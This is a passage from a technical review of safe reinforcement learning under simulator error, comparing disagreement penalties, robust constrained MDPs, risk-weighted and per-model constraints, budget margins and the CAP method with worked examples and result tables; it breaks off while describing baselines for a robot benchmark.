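The condition is needed only because v is a variance. Discrepancy is a distance, in metres say, so v is in square metres. When the spread of the predictions falls from 10 centimetres to 1, the variance falls by a factor of 100, so a λ that gives the right penalty at 10 centimetres is ten times too small at 1 centimetre, unless a minimum spread rules out such cases. Using the standard deviation √v would avoid this. Both m and √V are at most √v, so the bound becomes (2 + 4√ε)√v + (4/3)wε plus the terms in n, and c₃ is not needed. As and colleagues say they chose their estimator because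 it is easy to implement, and that it may not be the tightest available.

### The three-state example with an estimated penalty

In the three-state example with a model error of 0.05, the budget is 4.95 and only action B is safe. The simulators are identical, but v is not zero because each simulator draws its next state at random, and some land in state 1 while others land in state 2.

The simulated probability of state 1 is 0.55 for A and 0.50 for B, so the expected sample variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 for A and 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 for B. These variances reflect randomness alone, and B, the safe action, receives the slightly larger penalty.

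After the first move, v is zero, so the penalty again applies only at the start. The trained policy can mix the two actions at random, and it will choose A as often as the budget allows because A earns more reward.

| λ | Surrogate cost return of A | Surrogate cost return of B | Largest share of A within the budget | True cost return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.95 | 4.50 | 100% | 5.40 |
| 1 | 5.20 | 4.75 | 45% | 5.15 |
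| 1.8 | 5.40 | 4.95 | 0% | 4.95 |
| 2 | 5.45 | 5.00 | no policy qualifies | – |

Any λ below 1.8 allows some use of A, which pushes the true cost return over budget, and a higher λ excludes B as well. So only 1.8 is both feasible and safe, and with a slight error in estimating v, even 1.8 would no longer be both.

In general, the right λ for this problem is 36 times the model error, but v for action B is 0.25 whatever the error is, so the person who sets λ has to supply all the information about the error. The theorem does not help with this, because C₁ is about 4 at the start state, which implies a λ of about 36, twenty times too large.

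Identical simulators would always predict the same next state if they were deterministic or shared the same random draws. The estimate would then be zero no matter how large the real gap was, and training would choose A for every λ.

### Other measures of disagreement

The idea of penalising disagreement comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings and the simulators are neural networks trained on those recordings. The theory in that field also required a limit on true model error, but the working programs used something else.

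*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair counts as known only if the total variation between the learned and true predictions is guaranteed to be below a threshold. From an unknown pair, the simulated run moves to a halting state with a low reward and stays there. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version treats a pair as unknown if the largest distance between any two simulators' predictions exceeds a threshold.

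Yu and colleagues prove their result for an "admissible" error estimator, one that is never smaller than the true error, but say that their program estimates the error heuristically. MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any member of the ensemble predicts for the next state. The meta-review that NeurIPS published with the paper called this gap between theory and implementation the most important limitation, though the reviewers all favoured acceptance.

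Ensemble variance combines both kinds of information. It is the average of the variances that the members predict plus the variance of their mean predictions. SPiDR's v estimates the same quantity from one random next state per member. Two cases with five models predicting a position show how far the measures can differ:

| Predictions | Largest distance between means (MOReL) | Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | Ensemble variance |
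|---|---|---|---|
| All predict 1.0 m, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m | 0 | 0.1 m | 0.01 m² |
| 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 m, with no randomness | 0.2 m | 0 | 0.005 m² |

MOPO's measure is always zero for a family of deterministic simulators, so it is useless there, but MOReL's measure leads to a simpler guarantee than Theorem C.8. Yu and colleagues note that when both the model and the true system are deterministic, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two predicted states. Let Δ be the distance between the two most distant predictions in the ensemble. If the real next state is a weighted average of the predictions, no member's prediction is farther from it than Δ. If the real next state lies a distance δ from the set of all such averages, no member's error exceeds Δ + δ.

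This argument needs no KL condition and no minimum spread. It covers only the members of the ensemble, so the ensemble should include the simulator that generates the run, but SPiDR's ensemble leaves it out. The argument also separates the error that disagreement can reveal, Δ, from the error the members share, δ. For a robot with dozens of state variables, δ is practically never zero, because the weighted averages of eight predictions fill at most seven dimensions. The size of δ is therefore what matters, and nobody can determine it from the simulators.

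### How well disagreement predicts error

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared six such measures with true error on two simulated robots, a running "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts all the errors in the right order and 0 if the two are unrelated. On recordings from policies that the models had not been trained on, the standard deviation of the ensemble scored 0.82 and 0.79, MOReL's measure 0.79 and 0.77, and MOPO's 0.78 and 0.71. Two measures based on the likelihoods of the predictions did much worse, with scores as low as 0.03.

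Their other test is more relevant to safety. They trained policies inside the learned models without any penalty and kept the five whose returns the models overestimated most. These policies were exploiting the models' errors. On the states they visited, the score for the cheetah dropped from 0.82 to 0.61, while the hopper's stayed at 0.79. Lu and colleagues concluded that detecting the errors that training exploits needs further work.

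They also found that adding members to the ensemble changes measures based on a maximum, because a larger ensemble contains more extreme members. The ensemble variance hardly changes, so an engineer can add members without choosing λ again. The choice between the variance and its square root made a real difference, even though both rank errors in the same order. The variance never did well on the hopper tasks but gave significant gains on the cheetah.

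SPiDR's guarantee requires a large enough penalty as well as a correct ranking. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the two separately on a published model of a four-legged robot. The model comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), which penalises reward by the disagreement among five learned predictors. The rank correlation between disagreement and true error was 0.83 for a single step and 0.90 over 100 steps. But the average one-step error was 8.3 times the disagreement, whereas a well-calibrated normal distribution gives a ratio of 0.8. The ratio was also too high, at 3.8, for ensembles that Singh trained and then tested on unseen recordings.

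Part of the reason is that the five predictors share most of one network, with 89 per cent of each predictor's parameters common to all five. When Singh trained separate networks instead, the ratio over 100 steps improved by a factor of 1.8, though these networks also had more parameters in total.

If the disagreement understates the error by a constant factor, a larger λ can correct for it. But Singh's correction factor for the published model rose from 6.6 at one step to 42 over 368 steps, so no constant fits every horizon. This growth matters less for a surrogate cost, because the proof requires a limit only on each one-step error and already accounts for how errors accumulate. The distribution of the errors is a harder problem. Even after Singh rescaled the disagreement separately for each horizon, only 84 per cent of errors over 100 steps fell within two standard deviations, instead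 of 95 per cent. Large errors, which are the most likely to cause a crash, were therefore more common than the disagreement implied. Singh trained no policies, so the effect on safety is unknown. λ also has to be tuned again for each machine, because the scale of ensemble disagreement varies from task to task, as *UNIQ* (2026) points out.

The results are worse for models that predict a compressed summary of camera images instead of positions and speeds. For one family of these models, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.678 near the training data and 0.027 under random behaviour, which is no better than guessing. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that long simulated runs can drift back towards familiar situations even when the real system would not. Disagreement then falls while the true error grows, although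 disagreement in these models still reflected local, one-step uncertainty.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three models to predict how a block moves when a robot pushes it across a table. When they made the surface slippery, the models' one-step error rose to 2.79 times its previous value, but their disagreement fell to 0.77 times. A change of lighting, which doesn't affect the motion, raised disagreement to 1.13 times. The models had seen only one friction value in training and had learned to ignore how the block was moving, so none of them could detect the change in friction. They had far less training than the published model they copied, but that model ignored the motion too. Khan and Šiljak argue that more varied starting points for training would not help, because the models would all still ignore the motion.

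A family of simulators with different friction values avoids that failure, because their predictions differ wherever friction affects the next state. But the problem remains for anything the family leaves fixed. If every simulator omits tyre forces, for example, the resulting error adds nothing to the disagreement. The penalty may still help by luck, such as when varying motor strength causes the most disagreement at high throttle, where the missing forces also matter most.

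### Drawing the models from different physics engines

Varying the engine as well as its settings addresses shared errors more directly. Engines differ in how they calculate contact forces and advance time. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for a humanoid robot in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis at once. Its software matches friction, masses, motor settings and units across the engines as closely as it can, so the remaining differences come mostly from the engines' methods. A round of training took 5.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for the slowest engine alone.

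The paper includes a theorem that a mixture of engines has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single engine. The theorem assumes that some mixture is strictly closer to reality than every engine, which is most of the conclusion. This assumption fails if, for example, the real chance of an event is 0.60 and two engines give 0.50 and 0.55. No mixture is then closer than the second engine, and an equal mixture is worse.

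Mixing helps even less when the system is deterministic. If one engine predicts 0.9 metres, another predicts 1.1 and the truth is 1.0, an equal mixture puts half its probability on each wrong answer, and its Wasserstein distance from the truth is still 0.1. At a given state and action, a mixture can never be closer to a deterministic system than the best engine. It can reduce the worst error over all states if the engines are wrong in different states. The theorem also describes a simulator that picks an engine at random for every move, whereas each simulation in training stays in one engine.

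The experiments are better evidence. Lei and colleagues tested the policies on 14 motions in MuJoCo, a fourth engine they had not used for training. A trial failed if the robot's average body position was ever more than half a metre off. Policies trained on one engine succeeded in 3.6 per cent of trials (IsaacSim), 12.1 per cent (Genesis) and 50.0 per cent (IsaacGym), and policies trained on all three succeeded in 56.4 per cent. The abstract reports an improvement of 52.8 points, which is over the worst single engine. The improvement over the best is 6.4 points. For one motion, they also tried randomising the settings inside one engine. Those policies succeeded in 10 per cent of trials, as did policies trained on two engines, while policies trained on all three succeeded every time.

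Lei and colleagues report that policies trained on several engines with randomised settings also worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training, but they give no success rates or error figures. Their training had no safety limit and no penalty for disagreement, so the results concern only performance.

Several engines could still serve as SPiDR's ensemble. In the example with 0.9 and 1.1 metres, the mixture was no closer to the truth than either engine, but the 0.2 metres between them would produce a penalty where both are wrong. Using different engines would be harder in practice, because SPiDR has to place every ensemble member in the same state at every step. This is easy for copies of one engine but harder for engines that store contacts and joint positions differently. Different engines can also share errors, such as treating parts as perfectly rigid or leaving out the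 battery, and disagreement cannot reveal those.

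## Other ways to be conservative: worst-case models, many constraints, smaller budgets

The surrogate cost accounts for model error by raising the cost of each step. An engineer could instead require safety under the worst model in some set, require it under each of many sampled models, or keep the cost unchanged and lower the budget. All of these need outside knowledge of how wrong the simulators may be, but they differ in the form that knowledge takes and in how hard they make the training problem.

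### Safety under the worst model

A robust CMDP starts from an uncertainty set U, a collection of possible dynamics that the engineer believes includes the true ones. With J_p(π) and C_p(π) for the reward and cost returns under dynamics p, the problem is to

maximise min_{p ∈ U} J_p(π) over all policies π, subject to max_{p ∈ U} C_p(π) ≤ d.

If U contains the true model p\*, a policy that meets the worst-case constraint is safe, because its true cost return cannot exceed the largest one in the set. This argument does not require a Lipschitz constant, so it also covers all-or-nothing costs. However, training is harder because it has to search for the worst models as well as a good policy.

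Most of the theory assumes that U is rectangular, meaning that the worst case can combine any allowed prediction at one state and action with any allowed prediction at another. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from later steps to earlier ones, can then compute the worst-case cost of a given policy. But a rectangular set contains implausible models. For example, tyre friction is much the same all round a track, but the worst case may have low friction only where the car needs grip. The surrogate cost is pessimistic in the same way, because it takes the largest discrepancy in the family separately at every state and action.

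The worst model for cost often differs from the worst model for reward. For the race car, a weak motor might give the lowest reward, because the car takes longer to reach the goal, while a strong motor gives the highest cost, because the car hits obstacles harder. This breaks the usual way of solving a CMDP, which maximises J − κC while adjusting κ, the weight on cost. In a single simulator, J − κC is itself a return, with reward r − κc at each step, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it. In the robust problem, J comes from the weak motor and C from the strong one, so no single simulator has J − κC as its return.

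Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, show that training can get stuck as a result. Their example has two models and two actions, and the objective is also a cost. If the policy always takes the second action, shifting it slightly towards the first lowers the objective in one model and raises the constrained cost in the other by the same amount. The two effects cancel, so gradient-based training stops there, although switching entirely to the first action would be better. A small change to the example turns this point into a true local minimum. They prove that the resulting loss can be at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)), which is about 1.7 at γ = 0.9, where the total of either cost is at most 10.

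Their remedy, translated into rewards, is to guess an achievable reward R and minimise the larger of two gaps: R minus the worst-case reward, and the worst-case cost minus d. If training can bring both down to zero, R is achievable and they raise it; otherwise they lower it. Each update uses only the gradient of the larger gap, so the two gradients never cancel.

They originally published a proof that this method finds a nearly optimal policy. An erratum has since withdrawn that result, which As and colleagues cite as a guarantee of both safety and optimality. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample with three states and two models, in which gradient training can stay near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 even though another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1. They also prove that finding even a nearly optimal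 policy for a finite set of models is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for all cases unless P = NP. With a rectangular set and several cost limits, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any policy meets them all. With only one limit, this is easy to decide because dynamic programming finds the policy with the lowest worst-case cost.

These results concern finding a policy. An engineer can still compute a finished policy's worst-case cost, at least for a finite or rectangular set of models. By comparison, the penalised problem in a single simulator is an ordinary CMDP. If it has finitely many states and actions, linear programming solves it exactly.

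### Two ways to make the worst case manageable

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, allow mixtures of policies, where the controller draws one policy from a list at the start of each run and follows it to the end. They define a mixture's worst-case return as the weighted average of its members' worst-case returns, which makes the objective and constraints linear in the weights. If some policy meets the limits with room to spare, adjusting the multiplier κ then gives the same answer as the original problem, a property called strong duality. The definition is conservative because it allows each member its own worst model, whereas in reality all of them face the same system.

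The hard part is still finding the best policy for each penalty weight. Zhang and colleagues solve this for one kind of model set, in which the system follows the simulator with probability 1 − β at each step and may jump anywhere with probability β. They also assume a fail state that gives no reward and that the system can never leave. The worst jump is always to that state, so the problem reduces to ordinary training with the discount factor γ(1 − β) in place of γ. In a simulated car-racing game, they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.925 and 0.90. The resulting policies met the limits on slow driving and on driving near the edge under larger changes in motor power, inertia and braking.

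This trick works for Zhang and colleagues because their constraint requires a minimum amount of something good, which a smaller discount factor makes harder to reach. If the constraint instead set a maximum on a cost, a smaller discount factor would make the policy less cautious. The worst possible jump is then to a state that costs c_max at every step forever, so the correct version also adds γβc_max/(1 − γ) to the cost of every step. With γ = 0.95, β = 0.05 and c_max = 1, that is 0.95 per step. Even a policy with no simulated cost then has a worst-case cost return of 9.7 out of a possible 20.

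In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) update the policy in two steps, each with its own worst-case model. They first search for the worst model for reward and improve the policy under it, changing it by at most δ. They then search for the worst model for the constraint and move to the nearest policy that meets the limit under that model. The algorithm also has a version for continuous states. On two of three small test problems, it was the only method to stay within the limit, while a constrained method without robustness and a robust method without the constraint both broke it.

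Their theorem limits the size of a violation but does not rule one out. The bound is also very loose. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, the allowed shortfall is more than 130, although the constrained total cannot exceed 10.

Sun and colleagues warn that strong duality may fail under model mismatch. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) presents a later method that addresses the same worst-case problem without relying on strong duality.

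### The penalty as an upper bound on the worst case

The penalty and the robust constraint are closely related. Take one simulator p̂ and let U contain all dynamics whose predictions lie within a Wasserstein distance D(s, a) of the simulator's at every state and action. This set is called a Wasserstein ball. Lemma 4.1 of As and colleagues holds for any true system, so it holds with each member of the ball in that role. If L_C covers the slope of the cost value function under all of them, then

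max_{p ∈ U} C_p(π) ≤ C_p̂(π) + γ L_C E_p̂[ Σ γ^t D(s_t, a_t) ].

The right-hand side is the surrogate cost return. Every policy that keeps this return within the budget therefore meets the robust constraint, but the converse does not hold. The penalty is simpler because it avoids searching for the worst model, but this also makes the bound looser.

The three-state example shows how much looser the surrogate can be than the worst-case cost return. Suppose the model error is at most 0.05, γ = 0.9 and the policy takes action A. If only the first move can be wrong, the worst-case cost return and the surrogate are both 5.40. If every move can be wrong by 0.05, then in the worst case the system reaches the costly state with probability 0.60 and stays there. Otherwise it reaches the free state, from which it moves to the costly state with probability 0.05 at each step, so the expected cost from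 the free state is 0.45/(1 − 0.855) = 3.10. The worst-case cost return is then 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3.10) = 6.52.

The surrogate adds 0.45 at every step, or 4.5 in total, which brings it to 9.45. No system could reach that total, because the cost starts one step late and can be at most 9. Much of the excess comes from the costly state, where the penalty still applies even though no model error could increase the cost.

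### Giving more weight to the bad models

A compromise between the average model and the worst one is to average over all the models but give the bad ones more weight. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called RAMU. At every state and action they have a distribution μ over possible models, and they define the cost of an action by

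Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ ρ( E[Q_c(s′, a′)] ),

where the expectation is over the next state and action under one model, and ρ is a risk measure that combines the results from different models into one number. They treat reward in the same way, with the extra weight on models that predict low reward.

In practice, RAMU draws five models, sorts them by predicted cost and takes a weighted average of their predictions. With the risk measure from its main experiments, the weights are about 46, 23, 15, 10 and 6 per cent, starting with the model that predicts the highest cost. If the five predictions are 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5, the plain average is 20, the worst case is 60 and RAMU's weighted average is about 35.

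Unlike the penalty, this accounts for the direction of an error and whether it affects safety. If the models disagree about something that doesn't affect future cost, their predicted costs are equal and RAMU adds nothing. A model that puts the car farther from the obstacle gets less weight.

RAMU also needs only one training environment. To create alternative models, it rescales the observed change in each component of the state by a random factor after each step, up to 20 per cent either way in the paper's experiments. If the car moved 10 centimetres, the alternative models have it moving between 8 and 12. But rescaling a change of zero still gives zero, so if the simulator leaves out sideways slip, every alternative model does too.

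Queeney and Benosman prove that their problem is equivalent to a worst case over reweightings of μ. RAMU's guarantee therefore covers only the dynamics that can be obtained by reweighting the models in μ, although As and colleagues say that it lacks formal safety guarantees altogether. Reweighting doesn't help when all the models share an error. In the three-state example, the simulators are identical, so every risk measure returns the ordinary simulated cost, and training picks the unsafe action however cautious the setting is.

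### A separate constraint for every sampled model

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose SBSRL, which draws M models and requires the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in each one, rather than on average. They designed it for a system that keeps learning on the real machine, where every run, including the first, must be safe in expectation. No new data are available before the first run, so the policy must be safe based on prior knowledge alone, as in zero-shot transfer.

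They write the true dynamics as x_{t+1} = f\*(x_t, a_t) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and each run lasts T steps. The engineer supplies a first guess at f\*, which can be a simulator, and a number B that limits how large and how irregular the guess's error can be. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions, then generates random alternatives to the guess. The method works as follows:

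1. Draw M functions f¹, …, f^M from the Gaussian process.
2. Before each run, clip every function so that it stays inside the confidence band implied by the data so far. If the band is correct, clipping can only bring a function closer to f\*.
3. Find the policy with the highest reward under the average model whose cost return is at most d − Δ in every one of the M models.
4. Also require the policy to visit states where the model is still uncertain, up to a set amount. When no safe policy can do so, stop exploring and return the best safe policy.
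5. Run the policy on the real system, add the data and repeat from step 2.

The safety proof needs only one of the M functions to lie within a small distance ζ of f\* everywhere. The policy is within the reduced budget in that model, and the margin Δ covers the remaining difference. With k components in the state, the margin is

Δ = ζ √k T² c_max / σ.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which an error can occur, and the other from the cost a single error can add over the rest of the run. No Lipschitz constant appears, because the noise blurs small differences between predictions, as it did for the total-variation penalty.

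The number of models has to satisfy

M ≥ log α / log(1 − exp(−k(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where α is the accepted chance that no function is close enough, and exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that one component of a random function with mean zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere. Vignola and colleagues also assume that at least one policy is known in advance to be safe, with room to spare, under every model that the prior knowledge allows. Under these assumptions, every policy that meets the M constraints is safe on the true system, in all runs together, with probability at least 1 − 2α. A second theorem shows that exploration ends after finitely many runs with a nearly optimal policy, among those that the method can reach from the initial safe ones through a continuous series of safe policies.

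The formulas are impractical for most machines. With B = 1, φ(ζ) = 2 and α = 0.05, one state component requires 35 models and four require about 66,000. Keeping the margin Δ small is just as impractical. For a run of 100 steps with four components in metres, c_max = 1 and noise of 1 centimetre, keeping Δ down to 5 requires a ζ of 0.0025 millimetres, which makes φ(ζ) and M far larger still. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound on M can be large and report that far fewer models were enough in practice.

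In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the Gaussian-process version stayed within the limit in every run and reached nearly the best possible reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model broke the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, the Gaussian-process version also learned faster than ActSafe, an earlier method that spent its first three or five runs purely on exploration.

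For a real remote-controlled race car, they replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorems do not cover. The car drives round a barrier of tyres to a goal, with 60 control decisions per second. Its state has 45 components because it includes the last five measurements. They first trained on recordings of the real car and then continued training on the track. Over three repetitions, the car stayed within the limit throughout and improved on the reward of its starting policy. A version that constrained only the ensemble's average cost estimate had higher costs during training. These results are good evidence for constraining every member, but not for zero-shot transfer, since the models had already been trained on data from the real car.

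### Every model safe, or the average safe with a penalty

The policy in the earlier example has cost returns of 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 in five simulators, and the budget is 25. SBSRL rejects it because the cost return of 60 exceeds the budget. Training with the exact penalty rejects it too. If the true system might be the first simulator, a valid penalty must bring the cost return in every simulator to at least 60, so the average is also at least 60. With the estimate λv, training rejects the policy only if the average penalty exceeds 5, because the average cost return without the penalty is 20. Whether it does depends on λ. Constraining each model avoids having to choose λ and, like RAMU, does not penalise disagreement that has no effect on cost.

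The disadvantage of SBSRL is that one simulator with an absurd setting can leave no acceptable policy, because adding a simulator can only remove acceptable policies. Under domain randomisation, one such simulator among a hundred has little effect on the average cost. SBSRL must also estimate a separate cost return for every simulator. Its constraints define the kind of finite model set for which Kitamura and colleagues proved that the search can be NP-hard, although SBSRL assumes a known safe policy, which gives training a starting point.

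Constraining each model separately also fails when the models share the same error. In the three-state example, all the sampled models would be identical, so constraining each one is the same as constraining their average, and training picks the unsafe action. Only the margin Δ can prevent this, and the engineer has to set it from knowledge of the true error.

### Lowering the budget

The simplest precaution is to train with a budget of d − m instead of d. This is the same as adding a constant penalty to every step. A constant k adds k/(1 − γ) to every cost return, so requiring C(π) + k/(1 − γ) ≤ d is the same as requiring C(π) ≤ d − k/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, lowering the budget from 25 to 20 equals a penalty of 0.05 per step. (The two differ if runs can end early. A run that ends in a crash after ten steps would collect only 0.48 of the constant penalty, so the lower budget is the better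 choice there.)

The policy is safe if m is at least as large as the amount by which the simulators underestimate its cost. If the discrepancy never exceeds D_max, Lemma 4.1 gives m = γ L_C D_max/(1 − γ), and the engineer doesn't need an ensemble or an estimate of disagreement. In the three-state example with an error of 0.05, m = 0.45 lowers the budget from 4.95 to 4.50, which excludes A and just admits B. The smaller budget works as well as the exact penalty here because the error is the same for both actions.

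Lowering the budget can do harm when the simulation error varies from place to place. Suppose the car can reach its goal by a long route through well-modelled parts of the track, with a cost return of 22 both in simulation and in reality. A shortcut crosses a patch that the simulators get wrong, so its cost return is 18 in simulation but 28 in reality. The budget is 25. Lowering it by up to 3 allows both routes, lowering it by more than 3 and up to 7 allows only the unsafe shortcut, and lowering it further allows neither. No reduction allows only the long route, because the shortcut has the lower cost return in simulation. A penalty that adds 10 to the shortcut and nothing to the long route excludes only the shortcut.

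A lower budget is still useful alongside the penalty. SPiDR leaves out the terms of its error bound that do not depend on the state, such as C₂ε. These terms are the same at every step, so lowering the budget is a natural way to account for them, although their size is hard to determine.

The guarantee for the surrogate cost does not account for sampling error, which also needs a margin. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, study training in thousands of simulations at once, where each update uses only a short piece of every run. They start the simulations at different points of the task so that the pieces together cover a whole run. They add two margins to the estimated cost, one for sampling error and one for the fact that the states in which the pieces begin depend on earlier policies. If the total is within the budget, the policy's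 cost return in the simulator is also within it, with a chosen probability.

At 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives a sampling margin of about 17 for 64 simulations and about 0.6 for 4,096, if the individual estimates range from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Running more simulations shrinks this margin towards zero, but it does not reduce the difference between the simulator and the true system, which needs its own margin or penalty.

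The table sets out the options for a budget d.

| Method | Requirement during training | Condition for safety on the true system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement penalty (SPiDR) | Average cost plus penalty at most d | Penalty covers the effect of the model discrepancy | Choosing λ |
| Robust CMDP | Cost at most d under the worst model in U | U contains the true dynamics | Searching for worst models and a good policy together |
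| RAMU | Risk-weighted cost at most d | An allowed reweighting of μ gives the true dynamics | Choosing μ and the risk measure |
| SBSRL | Cost at most d − Δ in every sampled model | One sampled model is within ζ of the true dynamics | Number of models required |
| Smaller budget | Average cost at most d − m | m covers the underestimate for the chosen policy | Excludes safe policies in well-modelled states |

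## Experiments with models learned from data

Engineers who have no physics simulator can train several neural networks on recordings of the true system and use them as the ensemble. The networks' disagreement shrinks as more recordings arrive. If training continues on the true system, engineers can also measure the cost there to check whether the penalty is large enough. SPiDR has neither advantage, because it must produce a safe policy before the first real run.

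### From penalised reward to penalised cost

MOPO, the 2020 offline method that penalises reward, worked well on standard tests. One test used recordings of a mediocre controller on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists scores of 73.0 for MOPO and 43.2 for imitating the recordings, where 100 is expert level. The argument behind MOPO is still in use, for example in *WOMBET* (2026), which applies it to planning with a learned model.

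A penalty on reward makes uncertain actions less attractive, but a large enough reward can still outweigh it. In 2021 Ma and colleagues moved the penalty to the cost, where it counts against a fixed budget. Their method, CAP (conservative and adaptive penalty), also keeps learning on the true system. In each round it fits a model to all the data so far, finds the highest-reward policy whose penalised cost is within the budget, runs that policy on the true system, and adjusts the penalty weight based on the cost measured there.

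### The linear programme

With finitely many states and actions, CAP can find the best policy exactly. The trick is to search over discounted occupancies instead of policies. Write ρ(s, a) for the share of time spent in state s taking action a, p₀ for the distribution of starting states, p̂ for the learned model and u(s, a) for an upper limit on its error. The problem is to

maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

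subject to Σ ρ(s, a) [c(s, a) + γβu(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and, for every state s, Σ_a ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ p̂(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′).

The constraint in the last line requires the time spent in a state to equal the time that starts there plus the time that flows in from other states. Without it, the program could assign all the time to a rewarding state that no policy can reach. The objective and constraints are linear in ρ, so standard software can solve the problem. The resulting policy chooses action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) / Σ_a ρ(s, a).

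As with the surrogate cost, any policy that meets this limit is safe. Here total variation measures the error, and β is the largest possible value of V_c. What a learned model adds is a way to calculate u, since more visits to a state and action mean a more accurate estimate of what follows. If n(s, a) is the number of visits, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted chance of failure, Theorem 4.3 sets

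u(s, a) = √( |S| ln(4|S||A|/δ) / (8 n(s, a)) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy within the budget on the penalised cost is then safe on the true system. Corollary 4.4 extends this to all the policies in a training run of K rounds by replacing the 4 in the logarithm with 4K. Nobody has to judge how wrong a simulator might be, because this is determined from the data.

The problem is the amount of data the penalty requires. For an 8 × 8 grid with four actions and δ = 0.05, u ≈ 8.9/√n. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the formula is uninformative about a state-action pair until that pair has about 80 visits. If the cost is at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, β is 100 and the penalty is about 882/√n per step. With a budget of 0.1 per step on average, even a policy that incurs no cost would need about 78 million visits to each pair it uses before its penalty fitted the budget. Covering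 30 rounds instead of one adds only 16 per cent to the penalty, so the number of rounds explains little of its size.

Because this penalty can rule out every policy, Ma and colleagues replace it with λ/√n(s, a), where λ is a tunable weight (κ in their paper). The new penalty is still proportional to 1/√n(s, a), but its size is no longer backed by a guarantee.

### Setting the weight from measured cost

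CAP tunes λ by feedback. After each round it applies

λ ← λ + α (measured cost − d),

and resets λ to zero if the result is negative. With a budget of 25, a step size α of 0.01 and λ = 1, a run that costs 35 raises λ to 1.10. If the next run costs 30, λ goes up to 1.15, and if the one after costs 20, it falls back to 1.10.

This gives up the guarantee. The weight rises only after the real cost has exceeded the limit, so in the example the system has already had two runs over budget by the time λ reaches 1.15. The rule also lowers the weight whenever a run comes in under budget. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

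λ_T = λ_0 + α × (total measured cost − T d),

as long as λ never hits zero. If λ settles down, the average measured cost must therefore approach d. The rule steers the policy towards the limit, and since single runs vary, some of them will land above it.

The starting value of λ also matters. In the grid experiments, CAP first tries λ = 10 and halves it until the linear programme has a solution. It therefore starts with nearly the largest weight that allows an acceptable policy, and feedback then adjusts that weight.

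### Results on grids

Ma and colleagues tested this on 100 random 8 × 8 grids. Actions failed 20 per cent of the time, moving the agent in a random direction. Each method had 30 rounds of 500 new samples and a budget of 0.1 for the average cost per step.

| Penalty weight | Average reward | Average cost (limit 0.1) | Unsafe policies out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
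| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

Without a penalty, a third of the policies were unsafe, although the model predicted that all of them would stay within budget. Among the fixed penalty weights, fewer violations came with lower reward. The adaptive version had no violations and nearly the highest reward, because a weight that suits one grid is too small or too large for others.

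Ma and colleagues present this as confirmation of their theorem, but the theorem does not apply. The experiment collected 15,000 samples in total, or about 59 per state–action pair, which is too few for the formula to give a bound below 1. The zero is an empirical result about a much smaller penalty. It also seems to conflict with their appendix, where they explain CAP's unusually high reward in the first round by saying that the policy may break the limit there. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from feedback, because the fixed weights also lacked the search for a good starting value.

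### Results on a simulated robot and a racing game

For larger problems, CAP replaces the linear programme with a planner. On HalfCheetah, the planner tries 500 sequences of 30 actions in an ensemble of five networks, keeps the 50 best that stay within the cost limit, samples new sequences near those, and repeats. The penalty is the largest standard deviation that any network predicts, as in MOPO. The cost is the robot's speed, and the limit of 152 is half of what an unconstrained expert incurs. The reward also depends on speed, so every gain in reward adds to the cost.

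The comparison includes two methods that learn only from real runs. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training. FOCOPS corrects each update to bring the policy back towards the cost limit. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

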